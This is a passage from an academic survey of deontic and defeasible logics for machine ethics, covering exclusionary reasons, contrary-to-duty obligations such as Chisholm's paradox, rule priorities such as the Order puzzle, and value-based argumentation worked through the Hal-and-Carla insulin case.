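ASPIC+ treats undercutting as a separate kind of attack. Horty gets a similar effect by changing the definition of "triggered". A rule may have the conclusion Out(s), which excludes rule s and so prevents it from being triggered. He adapts an example from Joseph Raz in which Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The good education is a reason to do so, and the harm to public education is a reason not to. But Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests, and a rule based on that promise excludes the objection about public education, however important it is.

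Several philosophers, including Schroeder and Dancy, treat exclusion as an extreme case of weakening a reason. Horty, who once formalised a version of this idea, gives a counterexample. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major. If the colonel's order lowered the priority of the major's order below some threshold, the captain's order, which had lower priority to begin with, would fall below it too. Yet it seems the soldier should now obey the captain. Horty's definitions give this result because exclusion does not depend on rank. They also let a weaker rule exclude a stronger one, so a captain could cancel a major's order by telling the soldier to ignore it. The designer of a machine that takes orders from several people would have to block this.

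### Defeasible logic with "ought" statements

Dennis and Perea del Olmo took from Horty the idea that simple "oughts" are defeasible and built it into an existing defeasible logic that translates easily into the programming language Prolog. Besides facts, strict rules, defeasible rules and a priority order, this logic has *defeaters*, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. For example, given a defeasible rule that mammals live on dry land and a higher-ranked defeater that whales do not, the program concludes neither that a whale lives on dry land nor that it lives elsewhere.

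A conclusion is established if it is a fact or follows from the facts by strict rules alone. Otherwise it has to pass these tests:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule supports it, and the program can establish all of that rule's conditions.
2. The facts and strict rules do not establish its negation.
3. Every rule for its negation, including any defeater, either has a condition that fails or ranks below an applicable rule for the conclusion.
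4. If it is an "ought" statement, every rule for its ought complement fails or is outranked in the same way.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo added the fourth test. "Ann ought to go" has both a negation, "it is not the case that Ann ought to go", and an ought complement, "Ann ought not to go". The third test covers only the negation, so without the fourth a program could conclude both that Ann ought to go and that she ought not to. They expect the fourth test to prevent this, but leave the formal proof to later work.

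If the rules for going and not going are unranked, the program derives neither obligation, which is a single cautious answer where a default theory has rival scenarios. But the fourth test does not detect conflicts that depend on circumstances. "The agent ought to wait" and "the agent ought to rescue" are not ought complements, so with only the two rules from the bridge, the program would derive both, whatever their ranking. The modeller would have to add a rule that derives an obligation not to wait from the fact that a person is drowning.

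Several rules can also defeat the opposing rules together, even when no single rule outranks them all. Suppose a daughter telephones a hospital to ask for her mother's diagnosis. One rule favours telling her because her mother has signed a release, and another because the matter is urgent. A duty of confidentiality and a policy of giving no results by telephone oppose telling her. The release outranks confidentiality, urgency outranks the telephone policy, and the other pairs are unranked. The program concludes that the hospital ought to tell her, since each opposing rule ranks below one of the rules in favour. In a graph of separate arguments, the arguments in each unranked pair would defeat each other, and the grounded extension would be empty.

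Neither approach can add up reasons. In Nair and Horty's example, Max would skip an inconvenient wedding if only one of his two favourite aunts were going, but not if he could see both. Inconvenience outranks seeing either aunt alone, so the rules keep Max at home even when both are going. A modeller can add a higher-ranked rule for seeing both aunts, but its rank then has no connection to the ranks of the separate rules. A formula for combining reasons would also need exceptions, because two symptoms may each call for a drug but together indicate a disease for which that drug is wrong.

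### Covid-19 guidance and a refusal of treatment

Dennis and Perea del Olmo tried their program on a simplified set of Covid-19 rules. Under these rules, everyone ought to get vaccinated unless they have a health reason not to, and everyone ought to wear a facemask unless they are exempt. Unvaccinated people ought not to go to work or to the pub, but a defeater lifts the work ban for key workers. In the example, neither Ms C. nor Ms L. is vaccinated, and Ms C. is a key worker with a health reason against the vaccine.

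| Obligation | Ms C. | Ms L. |
|---|---|---|
| Get vaccinated | no | yes |
| Wear a facemask | yes | yes |
| Not go to work | no | yes |
| Not go to the pub | yes | yes |

The exceptions are separate rules, so a modeller can add one when the guidance changes without rewriting the general rule. Ms L. also ought to stay away from work because she has not done something else she ought to do. This is a first example of an obligation that depends on the violation of another.

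The medical case is harder. Mrs A. is 88 and lives alone. Her haemoglobin has fallen from 12 to 4 in six months, perhaps because of stomach bleeding that would be fatal if untreated. She refuses both treatment and the examination it requires, which would start with a gastroscopy. The rules lead from the blood results to anaemia, then to bleeding and the risk of death, and then to obligations to treat her, examine her and obtain her consent. Her refusal activates a defeater that takes priority over these obligations. But anaemia can impair judgement, so other rules lead to the conclusions that she is not in her right mind, that her refusal does not count, and that the doctor ought to consult her next of kin. A living will takes priority over the inference from anaemia to incapacity.

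Dennis and Perea del Olmo report three outputs:

- With only the medical facts, the doctor ought to obtain consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin.
- If she has refused consent, the doctor ought to do the same four things.
- If she has refused through a living will, the program recommends nothing.

The paper's objection that the program does not put consent before examination is more serious when Mrs A.'s daughter refuses, because the obligation to treat Mrs A. does not depend on her daughter's answer.

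The second output is also hard to derive from the logic as they define it. They enter the refusal as a fact, and under the second test no defeasible rule can establish the negation of a fact. The defeater should therefore still apply and block the obligation to treat, apparently leaving only the obligation to consult the next of kin. They report a different output, although this one would arguably be better advice.

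The third output is defensible, but the program reaches it through an odd rule that a patient with a living will is in her right mind. A living will matters because the patient made it when she was competent, and it does not show that she is competent now. A doctor who asked the program to explain its advice would get a bad explanation. Dennis and Perea del Olmo acknowledge that the conclusions of any system of hand-written moral rules are ethical only if the rules and priorities are right.

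### Weak and strong permission

The defeater for key workers frees Ms C. from the obligation to stay away from work. In *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret (2018) distinguish strong permission, which follows from a rule that expressly permits something, from weak permission, which rests only on the absence of an obligation to the contrary. Ms C. has only a weak permission to go to work. A rule that key workers may go to work would give her a strong one.

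Governatori and his co-authors recast deontic defeasible logic, a version of defeasible logic for obligations and permissions, as a system of arguments. They write O(p) for "p is obligatory" and P(p) for "p is permitted", and use separate rules to establish facts, obligations and strong permissions. An argument is a tree of rules with its conclusion at the root. A defeater can only be the last step, because no further step can follow from it. Arguments attack each other when they contain incompatible statements. O(p) is incompatible with ¬O(p), O(¬p) and P(¬p), so an explicit permission to stay at home counts against an obligation to go out.

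Governatori and colleagues find the justified arguments much as Dung finds the grounded extension. Weak permissions complicate the procedure because no rule produces them. A weak permission therefore enters an argument as an unsupported premise, and whether it holds depends on other arguments. For each argument, the procedure collects the other arguments it relies on and requires the whole collection to withstand attack. When two arguments attack each other and no other argument resolves the conflict, their conclusions are neither justified nor rejected, a status Governatori and colleagues call undetermined.

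If the Covid-19 rules do not mention parks, Ms C. has a weak permission to visit one, and a new rule against visits removes it. If an earlier rule had expressly permitted visits, giving her a strong permission, the new prohibition would meet a counterargument, and the matter would be undetermined until someone decided which rule should prevail. The distinction affects how an artificial agent treats gaps in its rules. An agent that needs only weak permission to act may do anything its designers forgot to prohibit, while one that needs strong permission can do nothing they did not foresee.

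Governatori and colleagues leave a priority order out of this system because earlier work had shown how to rewrite a ranked set of rules as an unranked one that supports the same conclusions. The rewriting simplifies the logic, but somebody still has to decide which rule should prevail when two conflict.

### Where priorities come from

Nair and Horty describe several sources of priority. A rule about penguins takes precedence over a rule about birds because it is more specific. A meteorologist's forecast counts for more than a passer-by's because she is more reliable, and a colonel's order overrides a major's because he has more authority. None of these sources determines whether the delivery agent should rescue or wait. Baum and colleagues assume that rescue ranks higher, but someone could follow Ross and object that the duty not to injure the person on the bridge is more stringent.

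A further source is argument about the priorities themselves. Brewka's *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* (1994) held that realistic applications need such argument and showed how to state priorities inside the logical language. Horty's variable priority theories use this technique, so that a rule can have a ranking as its conclusion. As *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes, priorities then depend on the context, which is what the roadside case required. The dispute about the bridge might add three rules:

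- Injury rule: waiting avoids injuring someone ⇒ the waiting rule outranks the drowning rule.
- Deadline rule: the person in the water will soon be dead ⇒ the drowning rule outranks the waiting rule.
- Reversibility rule: the agent can pull out anyone it pushes in ⇒ the deadline rule outranks the injury rule.

The facts now include the conditions of these rules and the principle that no two rules can outrank each other. To test a scenario, the program derives a ranking from the scenario's conclusions and then applies the usual definitions with that ranking. The scenario containing the waiting, injury and reversibility rules is not proper, because the reversibility rule ranks the deadline rule above the injury rule, and the deadline rule therefore defeats the injury rule. The only proper scenario contains the drowning, deadline and reversibility rules, so the agent ought to rescue.

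The rules determine the ranking, and the ranking determines which rules prevail. Nair and Horty acknowledge that this may look circular but reply that the account is workable. The program does not need the ranking in advance. It proposes a scenario and checks whether that scenario survives the ranking it implies. A scenario can fail this check, as the one with the injury rule did.

Priority rules could also lead to a regress. The deadline rule needed the reversibility rule to prevail over its rival, and an opponent could challenge the reversibility rule in turn. But a priority rule is defeasible like any other, so it stands unless something defeats it, and it needs no higher rule if it is unchallenged. Since the program has finitely many rules, the challenges run out. If they end in a tie, the original conflict returns. Without the reversibility rule there are two proper scenarios, one with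 the injury rule, in which the agent waits, and one with the deadline rule, in which it rescues.

Such a tie may be the right result. Nair and Horty mention Sartre's student, who is torn between fighting for the Free French and caring for his mother. His reasons for the two options may be impossible to compare. Other reasons are comparable but equal, like those for saving each of Sophie's children. In both cases, ranking the reasons would misrepresent them.

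This reply stops the regress in the program's reasoning, but it does not show that the last rule is justified. The reversibility rule may go unchallenged only because its author did not think of the shock and danger of falling into cold water. Thomason raises a related difficulty about where the rules come from. A person who learns a rule from experience has to tell counterevidence from mere exceptions, and Thomason is not sure that anyone knows how to do this.

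## Conditional and violated obligations

Under the simplified Covid-19 rules, Ms L. ought to stay away from work because she is unvaccinated. Her obligation comes from a conditional one, which applies to anyone who is unvaccinated. Logicians call the step from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one *detachment*, and there are two ways to take it:

- **Factual detachment**: A is the case, and if A then B is obligatory. So B is obligatory.
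- **Deontic detachment**: A is obligatory, and if A then B is obligatory. So B is obligatory.

Ms L.'s obligation follows by factual detachment, since she is unvaccinated. By deontic detachment, the man who ought to visit Tom, and who ought to hand over a letter if he does, ought to hand over the letter. With factual detachment alone, he would have no obligation concerning the letter until he reached Tom's door, and by then he might not have it with him. An agent therefore needs deontic detachment to plan ahead and factual detachment to respond to its actual circumstances. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that the two can lead to contradictory conclusions.

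### Chisholm's paradox

Chisholm's example consists of four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Sentence 3 expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because Jones has violated another obligation.

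| Detachment allowed | Jones ought to |
|---|---|
| Factual only | go, and not tell |
| Deontic only | go, and tell |
| Both | go, tell, and not tell |

Each row is unsatisfactory. In the first, Jones ought to turn up unannounced, which sentence 2 rules out. In the second, he ought to tell his neighbours to expect him although he is staying at home, so they may wait for him instead of finding other help. The third row contains a contradiction.

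Standard deontic logic leads to the third row. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, give the usual translation, with g for going and t for telling: O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t) and ¬g. The first two formulas imply O(t), and the last two imply O(¬t). Changing the translation removes the contradiction but makes one sentence follow from another. If sentence 2 becomes g → O(t), it follows from ¬g alone, because in propositional logic a conditional with a false condition is true. "If Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down" would be true for the same reason. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O(g).

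Another response is that the obligations hold at different times. Jones ought to go and to tell while he can still go, but once it is too late, he ought not to tell. Gupta and colleagues discuss a version of the paradox that this response cannot handle. In it, there ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog, so the violation and the obligation it creates hold at the same time.

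### Detachment as a step in an argument

Beirlaen and Straßer (2018), in *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, allow both kinds of detachment and let attacks between arguments decide which conclusions stand. Conditional obligations are pro tanto, and the conclusions that survive are all-things-considered oughts. A fact can also have the status "settled", which means that nobody can now change it. If the dog is settled, the main arguments are:

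- D: It is settled that there is a dog.
- N: There ought to be no dog.
- U: There ought to be no dog, so there ought to be no sign (deontic detachment).
- W: There is a dog, so there ought to be a sign (factual detachment).

The framework has two kinds of attack. In a *fact attack*, a settled fact attacks any argument that relies on an obligation that the fact makes impossible to fulfil. In a *conflict attack*, arguments for O(p) and O(¬p) attack each other. An attack on an argument is also an attack on every larger argument built on it.

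D therefore attacks both N and U, while U and W attack each other. Nothing attacks D, and D defends W against U. The grounded extension contains D and W, so there ought to be a warning sign. Without the dog, the grounded extension would contain N and U, and W could not be constructed.

The result depends on what counts as settled. Suppose Jones is not on his way but could still go. Then nothing defeats the argument that he ought to go. The arguments for telling and for not telling attack each other, and the grounded extension contains neither. Leaving both out seems reasonable, since what he should tell his neighbours depends on what he is going to do.

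Beirlaen and Straßer list three ways in which a violation can become settled. The deadline may have passed, as with an overdue library book. The act may be irreversible, as with a killing. Or a remedy may be impossible in practice, as when a dog owner stubbornly refuses to remove her dog and nobody dares to press her. Treating this last kind of violation as settled is risky when an agent reasons about its own conduct. The neighbours can reasonably take the owner's refusal as settled when they decide whether to put up a sign. But if the owner also takes it as settled, her refusal removes her obligation to get rid of the dog.

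A chain of detachments can also end in an obligation that the agent has already broken. In another of their examples, a host has invited Peggy to a party and cannot withdraw the invitation. If Peggy comes, the host ought to invite her friend Quincy. If Quincy comes, the host ought to invite Ruth. But if Ruth comes, the host ought not to invite Peggy, because Ruth and Peggy do not get along. The basic framework rejects only the last step, so under it the host ought to invite all three.

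Beirlaen and Straßer offer a more cautious version in which a settled fact casts doubt on the whole chain that leads to the violated obligation. The host then has no obligation to invite Quincy or Ruth. This avoids the quarrel but also discards the obligation to invite Quincy, even though his friendship with Peggy is as good a reason to invite him as before. Neither version yields the recommendation to invite Quincy and leave out Ruth.

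### Exception or violation

In the dog example, the fact attack removes the conclusion that there ought to be no dog, so nothing in the grounded extension shows that the owner has done wrong. Yet there are two quite different explanations for an unmet obligation. Either the obligation did not apply, or someone violated it. Van der Torre and Tan (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, call the task of telling these apart the diagnostic problem. They illustrate it with rules for holiday cottages:

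- There ought to be no fence.
- If the cottage is next to a cliff, there ought to be a white fence.
- If there is a fence, it ought to be white.

Suppose a cottage has a white fence. If the cottage stands next to a cliff, the cliff rule cancels the ban on fences and the owner has done nothing wrong. If it stands on flat ground, the owner has broken the ban, though he has complied with the colour rule.

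Ordinary default reasoning can blur the difference between violating an obligation and being exempt from it, because it would treat every violation as evidence of an exemption. If birds normally fly and this bird does not, the bird is probably unusual. By the same reasoning, if cottages normally ought to have no fence and this one has a fence, perhaps it is an unusual cottage to which the ban does not apply.

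Preferring the more specific rule, a common way of handling exceptions, gives the wrong result when one rule bans fences and another requires any fence to be white. The colour rule is more specific because it applies only if there is a fence, and it conflicts with the ban because a white fence is still a fence. It would therefore override the ban for anyone who had put up a fence.

Van der Torre and Tan hold that an unmet obligation counts as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides it. Their motive comes from law, where offenders should have as few opportunities as possible to claim that their conduct was exceptional. To apply this principle, they must stop the colour rule from counting as an override. They do so by ranking possible situations in two ways, by how ideal and by how normal they are.

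The ban ranks having no fence above having one. The cliff rule reverses this ranking for cottages next to cliffs, so the logic classes those situations as exceptional. The colour rule only ranks white fences above other fences, so it does not conflict with the ban, and having no fence remains the best option.

The test for a violation also separates the owner's choices, such as the fence and its colour, from circumstances, such as the cliff. Roughly, there is a violation if the circumstances allow a better situation that is at least as normal, but that situation is no longer possible. On flat ground, the owner could have done better by having no fence. Next to the cliff, having no fence would have been worse, so there is no violation.

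This principle errs on the side of blame. Under it, someone who puts up a fence to keep a child away from an old well has violated the ban unless a rule makes an exception for wells. That may be acceptable in law if a judge can consider the excuse afterwards. It is less suitable for moral rules, whose exceptions, on Ross's view, nobody can list beforehand. A moral agent that uses this principle will sometimes condemn an act only because the agent's designers did not foresee the reason for it.

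Van der Torre and Tan also distinguish a cancelled obligation from one of Ross's prima facie duties that other considerations outweigh. The table relates the three cases to the attacks in ASPIC+.

| Case | Status of the obligation | Attack | What the agent still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence next to a cliff | cancelled | undercutting | nothing |
| Promise broken to help a stranger | outweighed | rebutting | amends to the friend |
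| White fence on flat ground | violated | none | a penalty |

The last row has no attack because the existence of a fence does not contradict the claim that there ought to be none. Beirlaen and Straßer acknowledge that their fact attack is not a standard ASPIC+ attack. They need it because they want conclusions that can still guide action. An agent that must also answer for its conduct needs a separate record of the obligations it has broken.

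### Recent treatments of the broken rule

Gupta and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a program generates possible situations and discards those that break a constraint. They write obligations as constraints and switch a constraint off when someone violates it, which is a simple way to avoid the contradiction. Once Jones stays at home, the constraint requiring him to go no longer applies, and in the only remaining situation, he does not tell his neighbours to expect him.

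They apply the same device to an example of Horty's, in which guests ought not to eat with their fingers unless the host serves asparagus, in which case they ought to. Serving asparagus switches off the constraint against using fingers. The program therefore treats an exception and a violation alike, although the guest has behaved correctly and Jones has let his neighbours down. A modeller could add a separate statement to record each failure, but would have to decide by hand which cases count as failures.

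In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, Parent (2026) uses "drowning effect" for the disappearance of an obligation that should still hold. When this happens, no one can check compliance with the obligation, because that check presupposes that the obligation holds.

Parent mainly addresses a different error, which arises when a logic has only one ranking of situations, from best to worst. Suppose nobody eats with their fingers in the best situations, but guests do in the best situations with asparagus. Then the best situations contain no asparagus. The logic then makes serving asparagus wrong merely because it is an exception to the rule about fingers. James Delgrande's 2020 account avoids this result, but only by dropping the general ban on eating with fingers, even when there is no asparagus.

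Like van der Torre and Tan, Parent ranks situations separately by ideality and normality, but he uses a different method for each. His ideality ranking ignores a breach of a general obligation if the agent complies with a more specific obligation that overrides it. For example, eating asparagus with one's fingers ranks as high as eating something else with a fork. Eating asparagus can be unusual without being forbidden, and the general ban on eating with one's fingers still holds.

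One obligation overrides another in Parent's logic if it passes three tests:

1. Given the fixed facts, nobody can fulfil both obligations.
2. The overriding obligation has the more specific condition.
3. Its condition is logically consistent with fulfilling the other obligation.

The third test, which Parent takes from earlier work by Tan and van der Torre, prevents a contrary-to-duty obligation from overriding the obligation whose violation it addresses. The cliff rule can override the ban on fences because being next to a cliff is consistent with having no fence, but the colour rule cannot, because it applies only when there is a fence. The test also handles another example from the literature, "do not kill, but if you kill, do it gently". Killing is inconsistent with not killing, so the second instruction cannot override the first.

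As Parent states it, however, the third test uses only propositional logic, while the first also uses fixed facts about the world. Suppose the rule is "if you poison someone, you ought to kill him gently", and the fixed facts include that poisoning kills. "You poison him" and "you do not kill him" are consistent in propositional logic alone, so the rule passes all three tests and overrides the ban on killing. A modeller who notices the problem can prevent it by changing the condition to "if you kill someone with poison".

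The tests also cover only conflicts in which one condition is more specific than the other. "He promised to meet his friend" and "a stranger lies injured" are unrelated conditions, so neither obligation overrides the other.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning*, from December 2025, attaches exceptions to the proof. Each derived statement has a list of what must follow from the assumptions and what must not. In one example, taken from Plato, a person ought to return what he has borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. A rule for returning weapons could list the owner's madness among the things that must not follow, and readers could check that condition in the proof.

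This lets a modeller separate exceptions from violations directly. The list attached to the ban on fences should include the cliff but not the fence. But the logic does not determine what belongs on the list, and the agent still has to choose when a conflict remains unresolved.

### Conflicts along a chain

Priorities between rules do not always determine which argument should prevail, because an argument may use several rules of different rank. Horty's Order puzzle, which Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, use as their main example, shows the difficulty. Three officers give a corporal standing orders for the winter:

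- Captain (rank 1): heat the room.
- Major (rank 2): keep the window shut.
- Colonel (rank 3, the highest): if the room is heated, open the window.

The corporal can argue from the Captain's order that he ought to heat the room. From that conclusion and the Colonel's order, he can then argue by deontic detachment that he ought to open the window. The Major's order supports a conflicting argument that he ought to keep the window shut.

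ASPIC+ offers two principles for comparing such arguments. The *last-link* principle compares the last defeasible rule in each. The argument for opening the window ends with a rule of rank 3, which beats rank 2, so the corporal ought to heat the room and open the window. The *weakest-link* principle compares the weakest rule in each. The argument for opening the window depends on a rule of rank 1, which loses to rank 2, so he ought to heat the room and keep the window shut.

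Applying the weakest-link principle also requires choosing how to compare sets of rules. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) describes two ways. On the *elitist* comparison, one set is weaker than another if some rule in it ranks below every rule in the other. On the *democratic* comparison, it is weaker if every rule in it ranks below some rule in the other. The sets here have ranks {1, 3} and {2}. The elitist comparison makes {1, 3} weaker, because 1 is below 2, which gives the weakest-link verdict that the window should be shut. The democratic comparison makes {2} weaker, because 2 is below 3, so the window should be open.

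The argument for the weakest link is that the Colonel's order applies only because the Captain wants the room heated. If the chain defeats the Major's order, a captain's order can lead to a window being opened that a major has ordered shut. The argument for the last link is that the corporal ought to heat the room in any case, and once he does, the Colonel's order applies and outranks the Major's.

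A change in the facts strengthens the case for the last-link principle. Suppose the corporal follows the weakest-link advice and turns on the heating. The heat is now a fact, so he can reach the Colonel's conclusion by factual detachment, without the Captain's order. The weakest rule in that argument has rank 3, so under the weakest-link principle he should now open the window. The weakest-link advice to heat the room and keep the window shut therefore changes once he turns on the heating, while the last-link advice stays the same.

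Liao and colleagues compare these principles with three procedures that logicians had developed for ranked norms without using arguments.

*Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition holds and that causes no conflict. At first, only the conditions of the Captain's and the Major's orders hold. *Greedy* applies the Major's order, then the Captain's. The condition of the Colonel's order now holds, but *Greedy* skips that order because it conflicts with keeping the window shut.

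*Reduction* starts from a guessed outcome, treats every norm that would apply in that outcome as unconditional, and runs Greedy on the result. The guess is accepted if Greedy returns the same outcome, a check that resembles Horty's test for a proper scenario. If the guess is a heated room and an open window, all three orders become unconditional. Greedy takes the Colonel's order first and the Captain's last, and returns the guessed outcome. A guess of a heated room and a shut window fails because Greedy again returns an open window.

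*Optimization* goes through the norms from the highest rank down and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept, whether or not its condition holds yet. It keeps the Colonel's and the Major's orders and rejects the Captain's, because heating the room would make the other two conflict. The only obligation left is to keep the window shut.

| Procedure | Principle | The corporal ought to | Order he disobeys |
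|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | weakest link | heat, shut | Colonel's |
| Reduction | last link | heat, open | Major's |
| Optimization | neither | shut | Captain's, if he leaves the heating off |

The pattern in the table holds beyond this example. Liao and colleagues show that, whenever no two norms have the same rank, Greedy gives the same results as the weakest-link principle and Reduction the same results as the last-link principle. To represent Optimization, they have to add further defeats that reject every argument using a norm the procedure has discarded. The designer of an argumentation system can therefore tell which older procedure a principle reproduces. The result does not show which procedure is right. In this example, Optimization has the advantage that the corporal need disobey only the lowest-ranking officer.

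The weakest-link comparison matches Greedy only if it ignores any rules that the two arguments share. Suppose the Major's order had also applied only to heated rooms. Both arguments would then begin with the Captain's order and tie at rank 1, although the conflict is between the Major's order and the Colonel's.

Sophie's choice shows that requiring every norm to have a different rank seriously limits moral reasoning. Pardo, Yu and colleagues study default rules in modular orders, which allow ties, in *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation*. Parent's tests do not settle the Order puzzle either, since "it is winter" and "the room is heated" are unrelated conditions.

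The last-link principle, which a contractualist framework described later also uses, produces a tie in the roadside example. The arguments for meeting the friend and for helping the stranger both end with the verdict rule, so their last rules are tied however far the rescue rule ranks above the promise rule. The weakest-link principle ignores the shared verdict rule and gives the expected answer that he should help. To get the same answer with the last-link principle, the modeller has to rank each application of the verdict rule separately, placing its use for rescues above its use for promises.

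## Arguments from consequences and values

The procedures described so far start from rules and rankings that somebody has already written, such as the corporal's ranked orders. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon start instead from what each available action would lead to and whom it would help or harm. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that people can settle everyday questions by applying principles but have to think through serious ones in detail. In his view, people then condense their answer into a principle, neither too specific nor too general, for use in similar cases, so moral norms are the result of serious moral reasoning rather than its starting point.

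Arguments from consequences and values suit agents that meet situations nobody planned for. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2016), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that an agent that can only obey norms is inadequate, because unexpected situations may require it to violate them. To judge when a violation is justified, the agent needs some understanding of the good that obeying or violating the norm would do.

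### The practical reasoning scheme

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon die without it. Carla, also a diabetic, has some in her house, but Hal does not have permission to enter. She does not need the insulin yet, though she will later. The question is whether Hal may break in and take it.

Their argument scheme for such questions has a positive and a negative form:

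- Positive: the circumstances are R, and doing A would lead to new circumstances S, which would realise goal G, which would promote value V ⇒ the agent should do A.
- Negative: the circumstances are R, and doing A would avoid new circumstances S, which would realise G, which would demote V ⇒ the agent should do A.

The scheme extends an earlier one by Douglas Walton, in which an action is justified because it is enough to achieve a goal. Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide Walton's goal into three parts. If Hal takes the insulin, the new circumstances are that he has insulin and Carla has none. The goal is the feature of those circumstances that matters to him, that he is alive. The value, Hal's life, is the reason this feature matters. In the negative form, G is a feature to avoid, such as Hal's death.

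The bridge rule from states to actions had a similar structure, but its premise that some state of affairs ought to obtain was unsupported. In the present rule, the value is the reason that the state ought to obtain. The conclusion is still only a pro tanto ought.

Walton attached four critical questions to his scheme. Dividing the goal into three parts raised the number to sixteen. A seventeenth question covers results that depend on what another agent does.

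| What they challenge | Questions |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Are they as described? Are they possible? |
| Action and consequences | Is the action possible? Are the consequences possible? Would the action have them? Will the other agent do its part? |
| Goal | Would the action achieve it? Is it achievable at all? |
| Value | Does the goal promote it? Is it a legitimate value? |
| Alternatives | Is there another way to bring about the same consequences? The same goal? The same value? |
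| Side effects | Does the action also demote the value it should promote? Does it demote another value? Does it promote another value? Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? |

In ASPIC+ terms, most questions in the first four rows undermine a premise. A better alternative undercuts the step to the conclusion, as the border tests did in the vaccine passport case. A harmful side effect supports an opposing argument, which rebuts the original one.

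None of the questions directly addresses whether the action would break a promise or violate someone's rights. The program can take promises and rights into account only if the modeller lists them among the values.

### Generating the arguments

To find the arguments, a program needs a model of what each agent can do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an *action-based alternating transition system*, a structure that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek had used to study norms among several agents. It specifies the possible states of the world, the agents, the actions open to each agent in each state, and the state that follows each joint action (one action per agent). Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a set of values for each agent and a function δ, where δ(q, q′, v) is + if moving from state q to state q′ promotes the value v, − if it demotes v, and = if it leaves v unchanged.

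In the insulin case, three facts describe each person: whether they have insulin, whether they have money, and whether they are alive. Nobody with insulin dies, which leaves six possible conditions for each person and 36 for the pair. Each person has two values, life and freedom. Dying demotes life, and running out of money demotes freedom, which here means the ability to act in a given situation.

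Suppose only Carla has money. If Hal does nothing, he dies, so that transition has a − for his life. The negative form of the scheme yields an argument for taking the insulin. If he takes it and Carla does nothing, she eventually dies, which gives a − for her life. If she buys more, both survive but she has no money left, which gives a − for her freedom. The program can build an argument from each + or − for each transition in this way.

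The signs record only the direction of a change, so losing the price of one dose and losing a fortune would both count as demoting freedom.

### Values and audiences

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what to do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, take from Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca the idea that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on its audience. From John Searle they take the claim that perfectly rational, fully informed people can disagree because their values differ. They identify an audience by how it ranks values, and define defeat relative to it:

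- Argument a *defeats* argument b for an audience if a attacks b and the audience does not rank b's value above a's.

Suppose Sarah cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car. The argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but she can ignore the attack if she cares more about the holiday. The attack succeeds for a car enthusiast who cares more about the car, and for someone who values the two equally.

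Statements of fact promote the value of truth, which every audience must rank highest. Otherwise Hal could dismiss the fact that Carla has no money because he preferred not to believe it.

After removing the attacks that fail, a program can apply Dung's tests as usual. If an audience ranks every pair of values, and no loop of attacks involves only one value, every loop breaks where an argument with a lower-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value. The audience therefore has exactly one preferred extension, which a program can find quickly. Deciding whether at least one audience could accept an argument is much harder. It is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

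Some arguments are accepted however an audience ranks the values. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a, where a and b promote one value and c promotes another. If c's value ranks higher, b's attack on c fails. If it ranks lower, c's attack on a fails, and a then defeats b, the only argument attacking c. Every audience therefore accepts c. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call such arguments objectively acceptable, meaning only that every audience under consideration accepts them.

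### Four situations and five value orders

Coleman had already argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Christie had objected that nobody should die because of poverty, so Hal may take the insulin even if he cannot pay. Christie concluded from this that Hal has no obligation to compensate Carla even when he can pay.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon build thirteen arguments about the case, assuming that Hal has no time to buy insulin for himself. These do most of the work:

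- *Survival*: Hal should take the insulin, to avoid dying (Hal's life).
- *Harm*: Carla has no money to replace it, so Hal should not take it, to avoid her death (Carla's life).
- *Cost*: Carla has money and Hal has none, so he should not take it, to avoid leaving her without money (Carla's freedom).
- *Compensation*: Hal should take it and compensate Carla, so that she lives and keeps her money (Carla's life and freedom).
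- *Replacement*: Hal should take it and Carla should buy more, so that she lives (Carla's life) and he keeps any money he has (Hal's freedom).
- *Thrift*: Hal should take it without compensating her, to avoid losing his money (Hal's freedom).

Harm and Cost attack Survival. Compensation and Replacement attack Harm and each other, and the published verdicts follow only if Thrift attacks Compensation. The remaining arguments mainly concern who has money, and they defeat any argument based on a different assumption about who has it.

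Atkinson and Bench-Capon then consider five ways for Hal to rank the values, from highest to lowest:

- *Morally correct*: both lives equally, then both freedoms equally.
- *Self-interested*: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's freedom, Carla's freedom.
- *Selfish*: Hal's life, Hal's freedom, Carla's life, Carla's freedom.
- *Noble*: Carla's life, Hal's life, Carla's freedom, Hal's freedom.
- *Sacrificial*: Carla's life, Carla's freedom, Hal's life, Hal's freedom.

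| Who has money | Morally correct | Self-interested | Selfish | Noble | Sacrificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | don't take | take | take | don't take | don't take |
| Carla only | take | take | take | take | don't take |
| Hal only | take and pay | take and pay | take | take and pay | take and pay |
| Both | take, may pay | take | take | take and pay | take and pay |

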